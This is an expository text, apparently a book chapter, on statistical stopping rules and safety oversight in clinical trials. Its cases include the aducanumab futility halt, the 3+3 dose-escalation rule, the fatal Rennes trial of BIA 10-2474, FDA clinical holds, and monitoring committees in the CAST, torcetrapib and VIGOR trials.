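A threshold of 20 per cent is less cautious than it sounds. At the halfway point, if the current trend is assumed to continue, it means stopping whenever Z is below 0.97. A trial with 90 per cent power would then stop early for 83 per cent of drugs with no effect and 9 per cent of drugs with the hoped-for effect. About half of the trials stopped for effective drugs would have succeeded if they had continued, so power falls from 90 to about 85 per cent.

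In *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong*, the biostatistician Emerson (2022) recommends a rule that stops trials less readily. At the halfway point its limit is a Z of 0.32, which corresponds to a conditional power of 65 per cent under the effect his design assumes but only 1.5 per cent under the current trend. With the same 90-per-cent-power design, this limit would stop 63 per cent of trials of useless drugs and reduce power by less than one percentage point. Emerson thinks people understand conditional-power thresholds poorly. He would choose a futility rule by asking whether the data have convincingly ruled out any worthwhile benefit, and how much the rule reduces power.

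### Binding and non-binding boundaries

Whether a futility boundary is binding, in the statistical sense, makes only a modest difference to the standard for success. If the final limit for Z is 1.96, 2.5 per cent of trials of a useless drug will wrongly show a benefit. If the trial always stops when Z is below 0.97 at the halfway point, the rate falls to about 2.1 per cent. With a binding boundary, the statistician lowers the final limit to about 1.86, which brings the rate back to 2.5 per cent. But if the sponsor then ignores the futility boundary and carries on, the true rate is 3.1 per cent.

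With a non-binding boundary, the final limit stays at 1.96, and the false-positive rate is at most 2.5 per cent whether or not the sponsor stops when the boundary is crossed. The draft guideline from the FDA, the US drug regulator, generally recommends this kind, mainly because the decision to stop is rarely mechanical and a committee may want to consider safety or other outcomes. A regulator that accepts only non-binding boundaries does not have to rely on the sponsor to stop in order to control the error rate, but it gives up any statistical means of discouraging the sponsor from continuing.

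### The halt of the aducanumab trials

The best-known dispute over a futility rule concerns aducanumab, an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen, the company developing it, began two identically designed phase 3 trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, in 2015. In these trials, 3,285 people with early Alzheimer's received a high dose, a low dose or a placebo every four weeks. The endpoint was the change after 78 weeks on a dementia scale from 0 to 18, where higher scores are worse. Biogen planned each trial to detect a difference of half a point.

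*Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule under which the trials would count as futile if conditional power was below 20 per cent for each dose in both trials. The statisticians predicted each trial's remaining results from the effect in both trials combined. Pooling works better than using one trial's data when the true effects differ only slightly or moderately, and nobody expected identical trials to differ much.

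In March 2017, while the trials were running, Biogen raised the high dose from 6 to 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for carriers of a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's, about two thirds of the participants. If the drug worked better at higher doses, as Biogen believed, patients who joined later would do better than those in the interim analysis. But the company kept the same futility rule. Emerson would have dropped the futility analysis at that point.

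The analysis used data up to 26 December 2018, by which time about half the participants had been enrolled long enough to complete the 78 weeks. An outside firm did the calculations and the monitoring committee reviewed them. The results met the criteria for futility, the committee recommended stopping, and Biogen ended both trials on 21 March 2019.

The pooled estimate had concealed a large disagreement between the trials.

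| High dose compared with placebo | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Decline at the interim analysis | 18% less | 15% more |
| Conditional power from the trial's own trend | 59% | 0% |
| Decline in the final data | 22% less | 2% more |
| Final difference in points (95% confidence interval) | −0.39 (−0.69 to −0.09) | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.33) |
| Final p-value | 0.012 | 0.833 |

A rough calculation shows how much the pooling mattered. If EMERGE was halfway through, a conditional power of 59 per cent implies a Z-score of about 1.5. Averaging an 18 per cent benefit with a 15 per cent harm gives a benefit of 1.5 per cent. If the rest of EMERGE had shown that average benefit, its chance of success would have been about 13 per cent, below the threshold.

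Biogen calculated the separate figures only after the halt. Nearly three months of further results had come in between the cut-off and the announcement, and Emerson thinks the company should have looked at them before accepting the committee's recommendation. The boundary was non-binding, so Biogen could have continued without raising the risk of a false positive.

### The reversal and the approval

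The final analysis had 65 per cent more observations than the interim one. On 22 October 2019, Biogen announced that it would apply for approval after all, Clinical Trials Arena reported. According to NeurologyLive, the company said that "the result of the futility analysis was incorrect."

By then Biogen had been working with the FDA for months. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022) includes the record of a meeting on 2 July 2019 that opened a "collaborative workstream" between the two (Aduhelm is the drug's brand name). Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, attended. The agency and the company later wrote a joint briefing document for the FDA's outside advisers, and Pharma Manufacturing's *Controversial Biogen Alzheimer's drug faces FDA panel* (2020) quotes the document's description of the evidence as "exceptionally persuasive". The FDA's statistical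 reviewers dissented and, according to Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab*, called for a new trial.

On 6 November 2020, the FDA asked the advisory committee whether EMERGE, viewed "without regard for" ENGAGE, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain (BioSpace, 2020). BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer’s candidate* (2020) reports that no members voted yes, ten voted no and one was undecided on whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness in light of the other studies. Members also objected to how the FDA had framed its questions. *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020) reports that some found it hard to separate the agency's views from the company's in the joint document. According to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*,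 the day-long meeting had no slot for presenting the statistical review, but the members had read it and found it convincing.

On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market based on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The surrogate was amyloid removal, although Emerson quotes Dunn telling the advisory committee seven months earlier that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". The trials also provided weak evidence for the surrogate. In ENGAGE the high dose removed a lot of amyloid, only 16.5 per cent less than in EMERGE, but patients who took it did no better than those on placebo.

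Three members of the advisory committee resigned, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*, and the FDA's acting commissioner asked for an independent investigation of the agency's dealings with Biogen. The company set the price at $56,000 a year and later halved it. The European regulator recommended against approval in December 2021. The following April, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, decided to pay for the drug only for patients in randomised trials.

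The FDA had given Biogen nine years to produce results from a confirmatory trial. In January 2024 the company announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial early. It said it was moving resources to other Alzheimer's treatments and had no new concerns about safety or efficacy.

### Did the rule misfire?

Biogen says the rule gave a wrong answer because two of its assumptions were false: that the effect would be similar in both trials, and that it would stay about the same over time. *Investigating Partially Discordant Results in Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab* (Mallinckrodt, Tian et al., 2023), a company study, concludes that the trials "should not have been terminated". It attributes their different results to two causes: ENGAGE had enrolled about 200 more patients than EMERGE when the dose went up, so fewer of its patients could receive the full course, and its high-dose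 arm happened to include more people whose dementia progressed extremely fast. In the study's analysis excluding the first 800 patients in each trial, the high dose slowed decline by 29 per cent in ENGAGE and 24 per cent in EMERGE.

This account is plausible, but the researchers constructed it after seeing the results. They also acknowledge that they cannot separate the two causes, because eight of the nine fast decliners in ENGAGE's high-dose arm were among the 800 patients left out. The difference in dosing looks too small to explain much alone. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues report that 29 per cent of the high-dose patients in EMERGE received all 14 possible full doses, compared with 22 per cent in ENGAGE. If the benefit were proportional to that share, ENGAGE should have shown about 17 per cent less decline. Instead it showed 2 per cent more, and its high-dose patients did slightly worse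 than its low-dose patients.

Critics thought Biogen had picked the better of two trials. Emerson notes that two trials give a useless drug two chances to look effective, so the false-positive rate for EMERGE was at least 2 per cent, whereas the FDA had historically wanted a p-value below 0.01 before it relied on a single trial. In Alzforum's *FDA Advisory Committee Throws Cold Water on Aducanumab Filing*, committee members say that either the positive trial or the negative one could be the anomaly. A simple weighted average of the two final results gives a benefit of about 0.18 points, with a p-value of about 0.10. Emerson accepts that researchers can analyse a trial stopped for futility, and that the results could even suggest the drug works, but he thought aducanumab needed a new confirmatory trial.

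Public Citizen's *Letter to the FDA Regarding the Review of Biogen’s BLA for Aducanumab* (2020) went further and argued that the collaboration had compromised the independence of the FDA's review. Emerson raises the possibility that a sponsor in Biogen's position could gain by stopping early, since ENGAGE was bound to fail and more data might have made EMERGE look less impressive. He has no evidence that Biogen stopped for this reason, and it seems unlikely, because the halt lost the company a quarter of the planned statistical information and delayed it by years.

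The dispute is partly about what counted as success. Emerson found two versions of the rule. Under one, the trials were futile if there was less than a 20 per cent chance that both would succeed. Under the other, which is close to the version Budd Haeberlein and colleagues give, they were futile only if each had less than a 20 per cent chance of success. The trials' separate chances were 59 and 0 per cent, so they would have stopped under the first version and continued under the second. Regulators usually want two positive trials, and by that standard the programme had already failed in December 2018, with or without pooling.

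So the rule predicted EMERGE's result poorly, but it was a good predictor of how the programme would turn out as Biogen had planned it. Whether aducanumab works is still unsettled, because the only trial that might have confirmed a benefit ended without an answer. Two later antibodies against amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, slowed decline modestly in their phase 3 trials, which makes a small benefit from aducanumab more plausible than it seemed in 2020.

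Biogen obeyed the futility rule in March 2019, even though it badly wanted a successful drug and could have continued without penalty. An independent committee had recommended stopping, and no one has shown that Biogen had seen how well EMERGE was going. Seven months later, after its staff had seen the data, Biogen reversed the verdict. The rule governed whether patients kept receiving the drug, but it did not limit what the company could later claim from the data. Emerson advises sponsors to decide in advance how they will treat results that arrive after the interim cut-off. Sponsors of paired trials would also need to write down what they will conclude if one trial succeeds and the other fails.

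## Toxicity limits and regulators' holds

Boundaries for benefit, harm and futility usually depend on comparing two arms, which can take hundreds of patients. If two of the first three people to take a new drug develop liver failure, their doctors have to decide what to do that day, so early trials use rules that count bad events.

### The 3+3 rule

Cancer researchers have long used the 3+3 rule to find a tolerable dose in phase 1. Before the trial they choose a series of rising doses and list the side effects they would consider unacceptable, called dose-limiting toxicities. They then proceed as follows:

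1. Three patients receive the lowest dose, and doctors watch them for a fixed period, often three or four weeks.
2. If none of the three has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients receive the next dose up.
3. If one of the three has such a toxicity, three more patients receive the same dose. The trial moves up only if all three of them are free of it.
4. If two or more patients at any dose have such a toxicity, the trial goes no higher. Researchers normally take the dose below as the highest tolerable one.

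If each patient has a chance p of a dose-limiting toxicity, the chance of moving up is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients is harmed. The second is the chance that exactly one is harmed and none of the next three is.

| True toxicity rate | No harm in the first three | One harmed, then none of three | Chance of moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
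| 10% | 73% | 18% | 91% |
| 30% | 34% | 15% | 49% |
| 50% | 13% | 5% | 17% |

At a dose that seriously harms half the people who take it, about one trial in six will go on to a higher dose. At a dose that harms 30 per cent, about half of trials will. The rule can also stop a trial too early. A trial that has to pass five doses that each harm 10 per cent of patients has a 39 per cent chance of stopping before it gets through them all.

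With three to six patients at each dose, a different threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. But the rule limits how many people a bad dose can hurt, and a doctor can apply it without a statistician. The only thing left to argue about is whether an event counts as a dose-limiting toxicity.

### When nothing has gone wrong

A run of patients without any harm is also easy to overrate. Suppose n patients have taken a drug and none has had a particular bad reaction. The 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate is the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

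(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The upper limit is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If none of 30 patients has a reaction, the upper limit on the reaction rate is about 10 per cent. With 300 patients, it is about 1 per cent. Showing that a reaction affects fewer than one person in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients with no reactions.

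The approximation is poor for very small groups, but the exact equation still works. The 3+3 rule allows a higher dose after three patients are unharmed, a result compatible with a toxicity rate of up to 63 per cent. With six unharmed patients, the rate could still be as high as 39 per cent.

The limit holds only for cases like those already observed, whether patients on a given dose or safety tests on an AI model.

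### Counting patients who are still under observation

In later trials, doctors expect some toxicity, so a common rule sets a tolerable rate, such as 10 per cent of patients within 100 days, and pauses the trial if the observed rate climbs too far above it. Older methods count a patient only when the 100 days are over, and in the meantime more people join and receive the same treatment.

Martens, Lian and Logan (2025), in *TITE-Safety*, borrow a remedy from dose-finding trials and count partial follow-up as a fraction of a patient. Suppose 20 people have enrolled. Four have had the toxicity, six have finished the 100 days without it, and ten are unharmed and on average halfway through. The effective number of patients is

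4 + 6 + (10 × 0.5) = 15

At the tolerable rate, we would expect about 1.5 toxicities, but there have been four. The trial stops when the number of toxicities reaches a limit, which rises with the effective number of patients. Martens and colleagues set the limit so that a trial with a tolerable rate has about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over its whole length, however often people check.

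The method was tested on simulated groups of 50 patients with a tolerable toxicity rate of 10 per cent. When the true rate was 25 per cent or more, it generally reduced the number of patients harmed by 5–8 per cent with a 30-day window and by 15–22 per cent with a 100-day window. It detected the problem about as often as the older methods did. The gain is larger with a long window because more patients are partway through it at any moment.

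Of the limit shapes in these simulations, the Pocock type had the least power because it used at least half of the allowance for false alarms on the first tenth of the patients.

The fractions assume that harm is equally likely at any time in the window. When most of the simulated harm came early, the false-alarm rate rose to between 5 and 7 per cent. This was a smaller problem than in the Women's Health Initiative, where a wrong guess about timing had made the planned test insensitive to early heart disease.

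### The trial in Rennes

All these rules depend on someone deciding in advance which events to count and how to respond. A trial in Rennes, France, had no rule for the event that occurred there in January 2016.

The drug, BIA 10-2474, blocks an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that resembles the active ingredients of cannabis. The Portuguese company Bial sponsored the trial, and a French contractor, Biotrial, ran it in healthy volunteers. France's social affairs inspectorate reconstructed what happened in its official inquiry, *Enquête sur des incidents graves* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016).

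From July 2015, successive groups of volunteers took single doses that rose from 0.25 to 100 milligrams. Other groups then took a daily dose for ten days, starting at 2.5 milligrams and rising to 5, 10 and 20 in later groups. Each group, or cohort, had eight members, six on the drug and two on placebo. By the end of the year 84 people had taken the drug, and Biotrial had reported no serious adverse event.

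That record would put the upper limit at about 3.6 per cent by the rule of three. But most of the 84 had taken only one or two doses. Only six had taken 20 milligrams a day, so the limit even for that dose was 39 per cent, and nobody had taken 50 milligrams a day. Bial and Biotrial chose 50 milligrams as the next step before they had the blood measurements from the 20-milligram group, as the protocol allowed. They had some grounds for confidence, since the expected exposure was no higher than in the volunteers who had tolerated a single dose of 100 milligrams. The inspectors still thought the increase too bold. Each earlier step had doubled the daily dose, and this one multiplied it by 2.5.

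The fifth cohort began on Wednesday 6 January. On Sunday, after his fifth dose, one volunteer felt unwell. Doctors saw him several times during the day, and his symptoms seemed ordinary and temporary. At about 6.30 in the evening, other volunteers alerted the staff. A doctor found alarming signs, and by 9.30 the volunteer was in hospital. In its transfer letter, Biotrial mentioned a possible link with the drug.

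From eight o'clock the next morning, Biotrial gave the other seven volunteers, five of whom were on the drug, their sixth dose without first calling the hospital to ask about the sick man. It called at about nine. He had been in a worrying state all night and had deteriorated in the early morning. By ten o'clock his score on the standard scale of consciousness, which runs from 15 down to 3, had fallen from 14 to 8. Staff told the inspectors that "nobody asked the question", that they had expected him back, and that the hospital hadn't called.

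Bial and Biotrial suspended dosing that afternoon. Between Wednesday and Friday the other five volunteers on the drug went into hospital, four with serious neurological symptoms and one for observation. The first volunteer died on 17 January.

An expert committee convened by the French drug regulator, ANSM, found that the harm to five of the six was clearly linked to the drug, though it could not identify the mechanism. A second committee looked for the same injury in the 84 earlier volunteers (ANSM, *Examen des données cliniques et d'imagerie cérébrale des volontaires sains*). Some had reported headaches or blurred vision, but the committee found nothing like the injuries in the fifth cohort.

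### What the protocol required

The protocol required Bial and Biotrial to pause dose increases if at least four of the eight members of a cohort had severe drug-related reactions of the same kind. For abnormal blood tests, vital signs or heart traces, the threshold was six.

This was a weak rule even for the events it covered. Two of the eight members were on placebo, so the limit of four in practice means four of the six who took the drug. If a dose caused severe reactions in half of those who took it, the rule would trigger a pause only about one time in three, while the 3+3 rule would trigger a stop about five times in six. The inspectors found that other protocols set the limit at a third of the cohort.

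The protocol also had no instruction for the most important case, a serious event. In drug trials, a "serious" event is one that kills, endangers life, or leads to hospital admission or lasting disability, while a "severe" event is one that prevents normal activities. The protocol also gave no conditions for stopping doses within a cohort or for ending the trial. Bial and Biotrial could stop at any time, but the protocol did not require them to do anything if a volunteer was admitted to hospital.

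d'Autume and Duhamel nevertheless concluded that the protocol broke no regulation and was in line with common practice. They blamed Biotrial for giving the Monday dose without asking about the sick man, and for failing to tell the other volunteers about him and ask whether they still consented. They also blamed both companies for the delay in informing ANSM, which received the formal report three days after dosing had stopped. Biotrial replied that no rule had required it to seek news from the hospital, and that nobody had established a link with the drug by eight on Monday morning. The inspectors accepted that the regulations did not spell out such a duty, but held that the general duty to protect volunteers was enough.

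Biotrial's defence is a good argument for written rules. People who have followed a routine without incident for six months will probably follow it again the next morning unless something requires them to stop. An independent committee would not have solved this problem because, as the inspectors noted, it could hardly have met between Sunday night and Monday's dose.

In March 2016 the French health ministry ordered that a trial be suspended immediately whenever a serious adverse event puts a volunteer in hospital. For first trials in people, the sponsor must then provide evidence that it is safe to resume. The inspectors thought there was little risk that this would tempt a sponsor to delay sending someone to hospital. They also wanted a quick way to restart after, say, a road accident, and preferred to let the sponsor and investigator lift the suspension themselves if they immediately gave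 the regulator their reasons.

A single admission is very weak statistical evidence, but false alarms are acceptable because a suspension is easy to reverse. If the rule had been in force in January, the five volunteers would not have received the sixth dose. They might still have become ill, since the first man did after five doses.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also revised its guideline on first trials in people. Van Bael & Bellis' *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation* (2017), a law firm's note, attributes the revision to the events in Rennes and reports that it replaced a 2007 version and took effect in February 2018. EMA's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017) describes new guidance on criteria for stopping a study, on reviewing safety data as they arrive, and on how adverse events should affect the move to the next dose. The guideline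 is advisory, so its force depends on regulators and ethics committees refusing protocols that ignore it.

### The clinical hold

In the United States, a company normally needs an investigational new drug application in effect before it can give an unapproved drug to people. The FDA can issue a clinical hold, an order that delays a trial proposed under such an application or suspends one already running.

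The main ground for a clinical hold is that participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. FDA can also impose a hold if the application contains too little information to judge the risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the sponsor has given them misleading information about the drug. It can stop a phase 2 or 3 trial whose design plainly cannot meet its objectives. FDA's *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2002), a draft guidance, adds serious violations of the trial regulations and false reports by an investigator. None of these grounds has a numerical threshold, so the head of the FDA division reviewing the drug, or someone acting for that person, must judge whether one applies.

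Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification*, nobody may receive the drug in a proposed trial that is on hold. If a running trial is put on hold, the sponsor may not recruit new participants and put them on the drug. Participants already taking it must normally stop, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. A hold may be partial, restricting only some of the work.

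To have a hold lifted, the sponsor must answer every problem the order identified. Under FDA rules, the agency must reply in writing within 30 days of receiving a complete response. The trial stays suspended until the FDA says it may resume, so the sponsor gains nothing by waiting. If the agency terminates the application, the sponsor must end every trial under it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Termination*.

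FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* records that some commenters on the proposed rule objected to the criteria and procedures for holds, but the agency put the power into its regulations in 1987. The power is unusual because it is binding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the FDA's comments to a sponsor about a planned or running trial are "solely advisory" unless they come with a hold order. Monitoring committees and the FDA's outside advisers can also only recommend.

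A sponsor's opinion of the evidence therefore matters much less under a hold than it did when Biogen considered its futility result. A company that ignored a hold would be giving people an unapproved drug illegally, and would later need the same agency to approve it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the FDA imposes holds, because applications are confidential and a hold usually becomes public only when the company announces it.

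A regulator also cannot order a hold until it learns of a problem. ANSM could not have prevented the sixth dose in Rennes, because nobody had told it that a volunteer was in hospital. Only the staff at the site could have stopped the dosing in time.

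## Committees that see the data and the sponsors they advise

A data monitoring committee can only make recommendations, and the sponsor decides whether a trial stops. According to FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), US regulations require a committee only for emergency research on people who cannot consent, such as patients whose hearts have stopped. Yet when a committee recommends stopping a trial because the drug is doing harm, the sponsor nearly always stops it, sometimes on the same day and after spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody publishes a count of refusals, but well-documented ones are hard to find.

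### From the Greenberg Report to the current drafts

A few trials had such committees by the early 1960s. In 1967 the Greenberg Report, written by a panel of outside advisers to the US National Heart Institute, proposed making them a formal part of large trials. The panel thought somebody had to examine the results during a trial to protect the participants, but that the people who designed and ran the trial might not judge the results objectively. For the next 25 years, committees were mainly a feature of government-funded research. Drug companies adopted them more widely in the 1990s, as more of their trials used death or serious illness as an endpoint.

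The FDA's 2006 guidance is still in force. It recommends a committee for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness, and describes one as unnecessary for most other trials because of the extra cost and administration. The FDA's proposed replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), notes that committees now oversee smaller trials than before, and sometimes a drug's whole development programme. In July 2026 the FDA still listed it as a draft that was not in effect.

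The E20 draft guideline also appears not to be final. The international council drafting it adopted a different guideline at its latest assembly, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, and its next assembly is in November 2026. Under E20, sponsors would discuss in detail with the committee beforehand any planned rule for changing a trial, to confirm that its members understand and support the rule (FDA's published draft). The planners of the Women's Health Initiative did much the same in the 1990s with their invented results.

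### Who sees what

A committee may have as few as three members. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a statistician. For an unusually risky trial, the sponsor may add an ethicist. Sponsors sometimes also appoint a person who has the disease but is not taking part in the trial.

The sponsor usually chooses the members, gives them their task and pays them, so the FDA describes independence as a matter of degree. It advises that members should generally have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor apart from that pay. The 2024 draft extends this to the sponsor's direct competitors. Doctors who enrol patients in the trial should not serve, because knowing the early results might change whom they recruit. People with strong opinions about the treatment, which the FDA calls an "intellectual" conflict of interest, usually should not serve either. The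 people who know most about a drug tend to have worked with its maker or formed an opinion of it, and the agency warns against defining independence so narrowly that it excludes them all.

The committee works under a charter, which either it or the sponsor may draft but both must agree to, ideally before the first patient enrols. Under the FDA's 2024 draft guidance, the charter should list the questions the committee will address, the recommendations it may make, the schedule of meetings, the data it will receive and the number of members needed for a decision. The committee should also agree in advance to be guided by the statistical boundaries. It usually recommends stopping when the results cross one, but the FDA expects it to use its own judgement, for example when a drug crosses the boundary for benefit just as a new safety problem appears.

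Meetings normally have two parts. In the open session, the sponsor and investigators can attend and discuss recruitment, missing data and the total number of events. In the closed session, only the committee and the statistician who prepared the analysis see the results for each arm. The printed report often labels the arms A and B in case a copy is lost, and the members receive the key separately. The FDA thinks members should have the key, because a committee needs less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit and therefore has to know which arm is which. Some people have argued that members would be more objective without it.

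Afterwards, the committee (abbreviated DMC by the FDA) reports to the sponsor. If it sees no reason for a change, the whole report can be "The DMC recommends that the study continue as designed." The sponsor cannot tell from this whether the drug is working very well or has almost reached the limit for harm.

The statistician is the person most likely to reveal interim results to the sponsor. Traditionally, the statistician who helped design and run the trial also analysed the interim results, which made sense because nobody knew the trial better. But if the managers later discuss changing the endpoint, that statistician knows which choice would favour the drug and may give this away by an expression or a silence. The FDA prefers that someone outside the company, with no part in decisions about the trial's design, prepare the closed report. It also acknowledges that the old arrangement had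 mostly worked well, and that an outside statistician paid by the sponsor faces some pressure too.

Companies often want to know interim results for business reasons, such as deciding whether to build a factory. The FDA advises against asking, but says that a sponsor with a compelling need should submit a written yes-or-no question. At a public meeting on an earlier draft, the FDA (2001) gave the example of a sponsor that wants to know whether its conditional power is above 60 per cent. The sponsor needs only the answer "over" or "under", not the trial's data.

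### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed these drugs believing they would save lives. The extra beats were a surrogate endpoint. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored a trial to find out whether suppressing them prevented deaths.

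Before randomising anyone, the investigators tried the drugs on each patient and continued only with those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, 1,727 of the first 2,309. This design favoured the surrogate, because by the usual measure the treatment had already worked in everyone who entered the comparison. Of these patients, 1,455 received encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo, and the rest were in the comparison of a third drug, moricizine.

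In April 1989, the monitoring board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide, and the institute did so. The investigators' *Preliminary Report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients on the two drugs, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths and cardiac arrests caused by disturbed heart rhythm, but 33 occurred among patients taking them, compared with 9 among those on placebo.

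It is easy to check roughly how surprising such numbers are. When two arms are the same size and the drug does nothing, each event is equally likely to occur in either arm. If there are a events in one and b in the other, then

z ≈ (a − b) / √(a + b)

For 56 and 22 deaths this comes to 3.8, which would be extreme even after allowing for many looks at the data.

A surrogate can fail in this way because a drug does more than one thing. The extra beats may have been a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death, in which case suppressing them would do no good. Encainide and flecainide also slow the electrical signals in heart muscle, which can set off a more dangerous rhythm. Counting extra beats could not have detected this effect, however many patients were tested.

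After the board stopped two of the drugs, the investigators continued with moricizine, which had shown no such harm at that point, in a second trial with modified rules. The board ended that trial early too, in 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment. The chance that the trial would eventually show a survival benefit was below 8 per cent. Most cardiologists did not give up on suppressing extra beats with drugs of this type until three drugs had failed across two trials.

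This trial is a fairly weak test of whether committees' advice is binding. The sponsor was a public institute with no drug to sell, and it had set up the trial to learn the answer.

### Torcetrapib

Pfizer hoped its drug torcetrapib would succeed Lipitor, then the world's best-selling drug, whose patent was due to expire within a few years. Torcetrapib raised HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, and people with high HDL have fewer heart attacks. Press reports put the cost of developing the drug at about $800 million. On 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive told investors that it would be one of the most important drugs of its generation.

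Two days later, on a Saturday, Pfizer learned that the monitoring board of its main trial recommended stopping it. Of the patients taking torcetrapib with atorvastatin (the active ingredient of Lipitor), 82 had died, compared with 51 of those taking atorvastatin alone. The formula above gives a z-value of 2.7, or a p-value of about 0.007, which is below the limit of 0.01 set in advance for deaths. Pfizer ended the trial and the rest of the torcetrapib programme that day. Its shares fell by about a tenth on Monday.

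Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) published the full results of the 15,067-person trial in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*. After a year, torcetrapib had improved both cholesterol measures, raising HDL by 72 per cent and lowering LDL, the harmful kind, by 25 per cent. But the final count of deaths was 93 on the drug and 59 in the control group, and major cardiovascular events were 25 per cent more frequent on the drug. Torcetrapib had also raised systolic blood pressure by an average of 5.4 mmHg.

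Because the drug raised blood pressure, its failure could be blamed on the molecule rather than the approach. Other companies took that view and tested related drugs without this side effect. Roche stopped its trial of dalcetrapib for futility in 2012, and Eli Lilly did the same with evacetrapib in 2015, although evacetrapib more than doubled HDL. A fourth drug, anacetrapib, modestly reduced coronary events in 2017, probably by lowering LDL. Pfizer made its decision in less than a day, but the field took about ten years to conclude that raising HDL this way was not worth pursuing.

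How much credit the committee deserves for Pfizer's decision is unclear. Once the company knew about the deaths, torcetrapib was worth almost nothing, because no regulator would have approved a preventive drug that appeared to kill people. Pfizer's managers wished they had a successful drug, but on that Saturday they had little reason to want the trial to continue. Without the committee, they would have watched the gap grow over months from a handful of deaths, and at each stage they could have told themselves that it might be chance. Instead, the committee gave them a single recommendation when the evidence had become too strong to explain away.

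### The VIGOR trial

The Women's Health Initiative, the heart-rhythm trial and the torcetrapib trial stopped for harm when their committees recommended it. In Merck's VIGOR trial of the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, the committee saw a comparable imbalance and let the trial continue.

The VIGOR trial compared Merck's drug rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck wanted to show that rofecoxib caused fewer bleeds and ulcers, and it did. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported 56 confirmed stomach and bowel events on rofecoxib and 121 on naproxen.

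NPR's *Conflicted Safety Panel Let Vioxx Study Continue* (2006) and an accompanying timeline describe what the monitoring board knew. In November 1999, 79 patients on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. According to the minutes, the trend was disconcerting but the numbers were small. The board voted to continue and to meet again in a month. In December the risk was still about twice as high on rofecoxib. The board again voted to continue, and asked Merck for a plan for analysing the heart results before the trial ended.

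| Trial and outcome | On the drug | On the comparator | Approximate z | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-rhythm trial, deaths | 56 | 22 | 3.8 | Stop |
| Torcetrapib, deaths | 82 | 51 | 2.7 | Stop |
| VIGOR, deaths or serious heart problems | 79 | 41 | 3.5 | Continue |

By this rough measure, the evidence in VIGOR was stronger than the evidence that ended torcetrapib. The comparison is a little unfair to the board, because a mixed category of heart problems and deaths is less clear-cut than a count of deaths. A committee that examines many kinds of side effect will also find some imbalances by chance, but a z-value of 3.5 is hard to explain that way.

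Critics focused on the board's chair. According to NPR, he disclosed in early 2000 that he and his wife owned Merck shares worth about $73,000. Shortly before the trial ended, he also agreed to a Merck consulting contract for 12 days' work over two years at $5,000 a day. Krumholz, Ross and colleagues (2007) cited these ties in *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* as a reason to doubt the board's independence. The shares alone would conflict with the FDA's 2006 advice.

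The decision can reasonably be defended. VIGOR had no placebo arm, so the board could not tell whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, as aspirin does. Rofecoxib was also roughly halving stomach and bowel events, some of them dangerous. The trial had only a few months to run, and stopping it might have left the question about the heart unanswered. The chair was one of several members, his consulting contract came after the board's last vote, and nobody has shown that his shares influenced him.

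The argument about naproxen is weaker than it sounds, though. Which drug was responsible mattered a great deal to Merck, but patients on rofecoxib ran a higher risk than patients on naproxen either way. There were eventually 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. For naproxen alone to explain that difference, it would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The published paper counted only 17 of the 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib, and in 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* issued an expression of concern about the missing three. The academic authors replied that these had occurred after the cut-off date for heart events.

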